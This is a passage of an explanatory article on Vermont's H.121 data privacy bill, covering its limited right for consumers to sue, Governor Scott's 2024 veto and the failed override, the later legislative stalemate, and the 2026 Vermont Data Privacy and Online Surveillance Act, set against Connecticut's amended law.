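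Only the attorney general could have enforced the rest of the act, including the limit on collection. Suppose the flashlight app had 150,000 Vermont users and collected their locations without asking. The users could have sued because the developer had processed sensitive data without consent. If they had consented, the collection would still have violated the limit on collection, but they could not have sued. Users also could not have sued a company that ignored their deletion requests or opt-outs. The compromise therefore did little about the shortage of enforcement resources that advocates had complained about.

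Even so, no comprehensive state privacy law gave consumers as broad a right to sue. California's allows private suits only over certain data breaches. Washington State lets people sue under its My Health My Data Act, but that law covers only health data. Consumer Reports called the Vermont bill's right to sue limited but "enormously significant".

H.121 relied on section 2461(b) of Vermont's consumer law, first passed in 1967, for damages in these suits rather than setting its own. Under that section, titled *Civil penalty*, a consumer can ask a court for an order to stop the practice. The consumer can also recover attorney's fees and either damages or the *consideration*, meaning what the consumer gave in exchange for the product. To punish the violator, a court can add exemplary damages of up to three times the consideration.

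These remedies suit ordinary purchases better than data. The University of Vermont illustrates them with a used car that the seller misrepresented. The buyer can recover the difference between the car's promised and actual value, or the whole price. For an $8,000 car, a court could award the price plus up to $24,000 in exemplary damages. Someone who uses a free app has paid nothing, so damages of three times the price would be zero. A lawyer could argue that the user gave personal data in exchange for the app, but would then have to persuade a court to put a value on that data.

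The March bill had avoided this difficulty by guaranteeing at least $1,000 per consumer. The final bill excluded most small companies and, because it had no minimum, also reduced the risk for large ones. Companies would still have faced attorney's fees and court orders, which could have been expensive for a business that depended on selling location data.

The final bill was harder on defendants than the March version in one respect, because consumers no longer had to give a company notice and 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The attorney general could offer a 60-day cure period before suing for the state, but it did not apply to private suits.

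To prepare for the two-year trial of private suits, the attorney general had to report by January 15, 2026, on how to design a private right of action, including thresholds to protect small businesses and companies acting in good faith. The report also had to recommend damages that would make enforcement worthwhile without rewarding frivolous claims. Legislators would then have had a year to revise the right before anyone could use it. They might have learned less from the trial itself, since a major case filed in 2027 could easily have been unresolved when the right expired.

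### A retailer, a platform and a data broker

A clothing retailer with customer accounts for 30,000 Vermonters would have had to comply with the act from July 2025. It could not have collected more data than its service required, and it would have had to honor opt-outs. But it would have been neither a large data holder nor a data broker, because it had data on far fewer than 100,000 people and a direct relationship with its customers. Its customers therefore could not have sued it under the act, even if it had sold their sensitive data. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to $10,000 for each unfair or deceptive act, along with restitution for customers, under Vermont's consumer law.

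A social platform with 200,000 Vermont users would have been a large data holder. If it sold their precise locations in 2027, users harmed by the sale could have sued even if they had consented to it. If each user paid $60 a year for the service, each could have recovered that $60 and up to $180 in exemplary damages, for a total of $240, plus attorney's fees. If all 200,000 users won the maximum, the platform would have owed them $48 million. Under the March bill's minimum of $1,000 per user, it would have owed $200 million. If the platform were free, users would have had to prove their damages or persuade a court that their data had monetary value.

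A data broker with data on fewer than 100,000 people could still have faced a private suit, but the act's general thresholds applied to most of its duties. A broker that had data on 5,000 Vermonters and earned all its revenue from data sales would not have come under the ban on selling sensitive data until July 2027. From then on, a union member could have sued if the broker sold a list that included the member's name and the sale caused harm. The member would have paid the broker nothing, so the likely remedies were a court order, attorney's fees and any losses the member could prove.

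The member would first have had to learn that the broker had the data. The right to a list of third parties would have helped, although a company without records for each customer could provide a general list instead. The bill would not have helped with a broker's files of property records and other lawfully available government records, because it did not count such public information as personal data.

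## The veto, the failed override and the law of 2026

H.121 reached Governor Scott's desk on June 7, four weeks after the legislature passed it. *Vermont Governor Vetoes Comprehensive Data Privacy Bill* (Miller, 2024) reports that NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and TikTok, asked for a veto within days of passage. Its main complaint was that the Kids Code would violate the First Amendment. According to MediaPost's *Vermont Senate Fails To Override Governor's Veto Of Privacy Bill*, advertising trade groups objected mainly to the right to sue, which they said would enrich trial lawyers without protecting anyone's privacy. Jim Hall of the Vermont Country Store, who had lobbied legislators for months against private suits, also called for a veto.

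The Connected Commerce Council began running ads on Facebook and Instagram on June 7. Some included a form for signing a letter that asked Scott to reconsider the bill until legislators could fix it the next year. The council warned in the ads that H.121 would make it harder and more expensive to communicate with customers, advertise online and use analytics. The claim about communicating with customers was as weak as it had been in April, but the claim about advertising was more reasonable, since the bill's broad opt-out could have reduced the audience for targeted ads.

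Miller also supports Priestley's account of the council's membership list, and names Amazon and Google among its funders.

EPIC, nine other organizations, 16 Vermont legislators and 41 individuals signed a letter asking Scott to approve the bill, according to EPIC's *Vermont Senate Fails to Override Vermont Data Privacy Act Veto* (2024).

### The veto letter and the attorney general's reply

Scott vetoed the bill on June 13. In a letter to the House clerk, he objected to the right to sue, the Kids Code and the bill's complexity (Scott, 2024). Attorney General Clark replied to each point the next day in *Statement From Attorney General Clark on Governor's Veto of H.121* (Vermont Attorney General's Office, 2024). She added that Scott's administration had been almost entirely absent while legislators, her office and businesses worked on the bill.

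Scott wrote that the right to sue would make Vermont "a national outlier" and more hostile to many businesses and nonprofits than any other state. He acknowledged that the right was narrow, but said it would still hurt mid-sized employers and that small ones already feared it. Clark called the outlier claim false because Vermonters had been able to sue under the state's consumer law since 1967. But that law gave them a general right to sue over unfair or deceptive conduct. Scott was right that the bill would make Vermont an outlier, because no other state's comprehensive privacy law included a right to sue over the sale of sensitive data.

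Clark's account of which companies could be sued was closer to the bill's text than Scott's. A ski resort with 300 employees would probably not have reached the threshold of data on 100,000 Vermonters. But the threshold depended on how many people were in a company's records, not how many people it employed, so a mid-sized supermarket chain with a popular loyalty card could have reached it. Consumers could also have sued any data broker the act covered, whatever its size. Scott's concern therefore applied to some mid-sized employers, though probably not many, and Clark was wrong to say that the bill excluded all of them.

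Clark also made the right to sue sound milder than it was. She said consumers could recover only actual damages, although Vermont's consumer law also provides for attorney's fees and exemplary damages. She said companies would generally have 45 to 90 days to take corrective steps, but the final text gave them no such period before a private suit. She said the right would expire in 2027, but it would have begun that year and expired in January 2029, as The Record's *Vermont governor rejects state’s tough data privacy bill* reports. Clark suggested that Scott might have been responding to an earlier version of the bill, but her description of a correction period fits the earlier versions better than the final one.

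Her argument about cost was stronger. She wrote that without private suits, taxpayers would have to pay for all enforcement through her office. Scott did not address this in his letter.

Scott pointed out that a court had already blocked a California law similar to the Kids Code as a likely violation of the First Amendment. He wanted Vermont to wait for a final decision in that case before risking an expensive lawsuit. Clark replied that the code would not take effect until July 2025, that its drafters had made changes in response to the California ruling, and that her office could defend it without more money. She was in a better position than Scott to judge her office's budget. But the changes did not remove the risk of a suit, because NetChoice, which had won the California order, was already making the same argument about Vermont's code.

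The objection to the code was unrelated to the privacy provisions, but a Vermont governor cannot veto part of a bill. Legislators had therefore given Scott another reason to reject both bills when they combined them in May.

Scott's last objection was that the bill's complexity and unusual definitions would burden small and mid-sized businesses, which already faced a new payroll tax, higher property taxes and new energy rules. Clark answered that the bill did not apply to small businesses, because it covered only companies with data on at least 25,000 consumers. This was true of most of the bill's rules in the first year, but by July 2027 the main threshold would have fallen to 6,250 consumers, and the health-data rules would have covered companies of any size from the start.

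Clark also said the bill mostly followed Connecticut's law and gave businesses more flexibility on data minimization, at the request of Vermont companies. The claim about flexibility was at best half right, because the bill was fairly flexible about what companies did with data they already had but limited collection more strictly than Connecticut's law did.

Scott ended by asking legislators to adopt Connecticut's law, which he said New Hampshire had largely done. He argued that regional consistency would be good for consumers and the economy.

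### The override votes

Legislators returned on Monday, June 17, to consider the veto. Eleven Vermont trade groups, including the Vermont Chamber of Commerce, had written to ask them to sustain it. The groups represented retailers, restaurants, ski areas, car dealers, fuel dealers and broadcasters, among others. They warned that H.121 could end loyalty programs, including hotel points, fuel discounts and ski passes for several mountains. This was an exaggeration, because the bill let companies share members' data when a benefit required it. However, a program with many partners would have had to justify each transfer.

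The groups also complained that some legislators had dismissed Vermont businesses as misinformed or influenced by big technology companies, and that this had made others afraid to speak. The complaint was partly fair, since a Vermont retailer could have its own reasons to fear a lawsuit.

Priestley spent the days before the vote looking for support in the Senate. On the House floor, she said companies should not profit from selling people's most personal data, such as information about their location, health or children. The House voted 128 to 17 to override the veto, but the Senate voted 14 to 15, six short of the 20 votes needed, and the bill died.

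The override passed easily in the House, although opposition had grown from three members in May to 17. It failed in the Senate because some Democrats did not vote for it. According to *Vermont Democrats make major Statehouse gains amid nationwide ‘blue wave’* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Democrats held supermajorities in both chambers until the November 2024 election, so they could have overridden the veto without any Republican votes. The Senate had accepted the compromise by voice vote in May, so the override vote was the first recorded count of its support for the whole package.

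The Record's *Vermont’s landmark privacy bill killed as legislature fails to override veto* reports that Priestley blamed a "massive lobbying campaign" and said she was already coordinating next steps. After the veto, she had responded on LinkedIn to the Chamber of Progress's message thanking Scott. The trade group's members include Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon. "You win this round for sure," she wrote to the industry's lobbyists.

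Her explanation is plausible but incomplete. The companies clearly wanted the veto and worked for it. But the Senate had been skeptical of private suits since April, when its economic development committee removed the right to bring them, and in May it narrowly rejected an attempt to restore a broader right. Some senators may have agreed with Scott. The Association of National Advertisers and Matt Schwartz of Consumer Reports both attributed the industry's effort to the threat of enforcement. Schwartz said companies feared the bill because it had "real teeth", while the advertisers said it would have brought a flood of suits from out-of-state lawyers.

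### The argument against settling for Connecticut's law

Soon after the override failed, law professors Neil Richards and Boston University's Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The Vermont veto is a step backward for privacy* that Vermont should not accept Scott's alternative. They agreed with the governor that H.121 would have made the state an outlier, but considered this the bill's main virtue. Richards had earlier defended differences between state laws to IAPP.

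The professors objected to "notice and choice", the system in which a company describes its practices in a privacy policy and assumes that anyone who keeps using the service has agreed. Few people read the policies, and refusing often means giving up services that are hard to live without. The professors argued that laws like Connecticut's give this system legal approval and then grant rights that consumers cannot enforce in court. They considered such laws worse than no law, because legislators and the public come to believe the state has solved the problem.

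Richards and Hartzog called H.121's right to sue quite weak and would have added a duty of loyalty, which would bar companies from using people's data against their interests. They also wrote that consumers would have had to give companies three months to fix a violation before suing, but the final text did not include that requirement.

The professors' criticism of notice and choice is persuasive, but their claim that Connecticut's law is worse than nothing is not. The law lets people delete their data and opt out of its sale, and the attorney general has enforced it. Connecticut legislators later strengthened it twice, so passing it does not seem to have convinced them that the problem was solved. The professors were more accurate about Vermont, where they expected lobbyists to rally legislators around a weaker bill.

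### The stalemate of 2025

In 2025 legislators separated the two halves of H.121. The Kids Code became law on June 12 as the Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code Act and takes effect in January 2027. The Senate also passed a privacy bill based on Connecticut's law, but the House commerce committee's leaders wanted a stricter one, and the two sides did not reach agreement before the session ended.

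The two chambers disagreed about sensitive data, collection and lawsuits, much as they had a year earlier. The Senate bill let companies buy and sell sensitive data with consent. In Connecticut Public's *Data privacy bill stalls in Montpelier*, Senator Thomas Chittenden, a Democrat who helped write the bill, said that sharing data could improve a service. He said Google's Gemini assistant answered his questions better because it had access to his Google account. His example supports letting a company use data its customer has given it, much of which H.121 would have allowed, but it doesn't support letting the company sell that data to someone else.

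The House wanted to limit collection to data "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to a company's needs. Joshua Diamond, a lawyer for the Vermont Chamber, said businesses could not tell what the standard allowed. Businesses also said that no state or federal law used it. California's privacy law already did, although it applied the standard to the purposes of collecting or processing the data. The complaint about uncertainty was more reasonable, particularly if customers could sue over each disputed judgment.

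Chittenden worried about frivolous lawsuits over technical violations and preferred to leave enforcement to the attorney general. Clark did not want to be the only enforcer. She said her office lacked the resources to sue on behalf of injured residents, and often lacked the legal standing, because the attorney general represents the state and not individuals. Her testimony mattered because the case for the Connecticut model depends on an attorney general who can enforce the law.

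Priestley and her House allies could probably have secured a law in 2025 by accepting the Senate's terms, but they chose to wait. Priestley said Vermont should hold out for the most protective bill possible. She planned to spend the summer winning over local businesses and working with legislators in Massachusetts and Maine on a common standard. Marcotte, still the committee's Republican chairman, accused lobbyists for Google, Meta and Amazon of "fearmongering", but thought a break would help everyone find something they could support.

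### Connecticut changes its law

Connecticut kept revising its law while Vermont argued over whether to copy it. Amendments signed in June 2025 lowered the thresholds for coverage, expanded the list of sensitive data and strengthened the rules on minors. They also gave people a right to contest some automated decisions. Most of these changes took effect in July 2026. In May 2026 Connecticut legislators passed another bill, SB 4, by 141 to 6 in the House and 31 to 4 in the Senate. It banned the sale of precise location data outright and created a single way to ask data brokers to delete personal data.

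These changes entered the debate in Vermont that same month. The House commerce committee was working on S.71, a Senate privacy bill whose six sponsors included Alison Clarkson and Nader Hashim, two of the senators behind the final changes to H.121. On May 12 a lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition gave the committee a document comparing a draft of S.71 with Connecticut's law. Three days later, Priestley answered its 49 objections on her own behalf in *Response to National Industry Lobbyist Comparison Document* (2026).

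She mainly criticized the coalition for using Connecticut's 2022 law as the national standard and largely ignoring its amendments. It had also treated several definitions as new when they came from the Kids Code that Vermont had already enacted. The coalition warned that the definition of biometric data would affect apps that let shoppers try on makeup virtually. Priestley replied that the draft excluded photographs and data derived from them unless someone generated the data to identify a person. The Senate committee had made a similar exclusion in 2024. The coalition also objected that the draft defined a precise location as one accurate to within 1,850 feet, while Connecticut used 1,750. Priestley noted that California used 1,850 but offered to accept the lower number.

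Priestley was right that the 2022 law was an outdated benchmark, but her answer to the demand for uniformity was less complete. She found precedents for most of the disputed provisions, but they came from different states, one from California, another from Oregon and a third from Maryland. Even a bill made up entirely of borrowed provisions can combine them in a way that no company has had to follow before. The burden would fall mainly on regional firms, since a national company operating in all those states already has to meet each requirement somewhere.

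She also described Connecticut as moving toward Vermont's approach. That was true of location data and data brokers, but Connecticut's limit on collection still depended on what a company disclosed.

### The 2026 act

Scott signed S.71, the Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act, on June 16, 2026 (Vermont Legislature, *S.71 (Act 145)*, 2026). The act closely resembles Connecticut's law as amended in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*, and takes effect on January 1, 2028.

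| | H.121, final text | The 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Those with data on 25,000 residents, falling to 6,250 by July 2027; lower figures for data sellers | Those with data on 35,000 residents or sensitive data on 3,000, or that offer data on 3,000 for sale |
| Limit on collection | What the requested product or service requires | What the company's disclosed purposes require |
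| Sale of sensitive data | Illegal | Legal with consent |
| Discrimination | Also unequal treatment that no other law prohibits | Only what other laws prohibit |
| Lawsuits by consumers | Against data brokers and large data holders, for three violations | None |
| First rules take effect | July 2025 | January 2028 |

The 2026 act uses the phrase "reasonably necessary and proportionate", which businesses had called unworkable a year earlier, but applies it to the purposes a company discloses. This makes the rule procedural. The developer of the flashlight app could again collect users' locations for local advertising by disclosing the purpose and getting consent, and could also sell the locations with consent. H.121 would have prohibited both. Vermont now appears to protect location data less than Connecticut, whose legislators had just banned such sales.

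The act kept more of H.121's health provisions. Companies of any size must keep health data confidential and cannot set up virtual boundaries within 1,850 feet of a health facility for certain purposes, such as tracking visitors. Residents can still get a list of the third parties that bought their data and use a browser signal to opt out of sales and targeted advertising.

In a few respects the act goes further than H.121. A company whose period-tracking app has 3,000 Vermont users comes under the act's main rules, while H.121's general threshold would never have fallen below 6,250 for a company that did not sell data. If a company knows that someone is aged 13 to 17, the act bans it from selling their data or targeting advertising at them. The act also gives people more power over automated decisions than H.121, which offered only an opt-out. A rental applicant rejected by a landlord's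 software can, where feasible, learn the reason, correct the data and have the decision reevaluated.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until June 30, 2029, the office may give a company 60 days to fix a violation. Legislators added a statement that they intend to consider a private right of action if the attorney general does not receive enough money and staff to enforce the act. The statement responds to Clark's warning about resources, but it does not bind a future legislature or specify how much funding would be enough.

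Vermont did allow private lawsuits in a narrower law that year, a new genetic privacy act. Customers of genetic testing companies can sue over violations, although until mid-2028 they must first give the company 30 days to fix the problem. Legislators also tightened the data broker law. From January 2027, brokers must post a $20,000 bond and check who is buying personal data and why. A proposal to let people make every broker delete their data with a single request, similar to one of the House's proposals in 2024, was reduced to a feasibility study.

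The law firm Snell & Wilmer, in *Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act* (2026), called the final version friendlier to business than earlier drafts and credited business groups that had pushed for alignment with neighboring states. Priestley's rebuttal shows one change. The May draft applied the minimization standard to both collection and processing, while the final act applies it to collection and has a looser rule for new uses.

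EPIC and Consumer Reports had urged legislators to vote against the bill in the hope of getting a stronger one later. They were willing to leave Vermonters with almost no general privacy law for another year. EPIC's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026) criticized the act for largely following other states' laws, which the group considers inadequate. The Future of Privacy Forum called the act one of the broadest in the country. Both judgments can be right, because the forum compared the act with other states' laws and EPIC compared it with the protection it thinks people need.

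### Priestley's move to the Senate

In November 2026 Priestley ran for the state Senate in the Orange District as a Democrat and Progressive against the Republican incumbent, John Benson. It was one of the year's more expensive Senate campaigns, according to The Vermont Political Observer's *Still Liveblogging Election Night in Vermont* (2026). Priestley won and was one of at least four Democrats who took closely watched Senate seats from Republicans.

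The victories gave Democrats a veto-proof majority in the Senate again, and Democrats and Progressives together won at least two-thirds of the House. Voters also reelected Scott (Baker and O'Grady, 2026, *Democrats gain across Upper Valley*). Priestley will therefore join the Senate while Scott, who vetoed H.121, is still governor. Her party has enough seats there to override another veto, but it also did in June 2024, when the Senate failed to override his veto of H.121.
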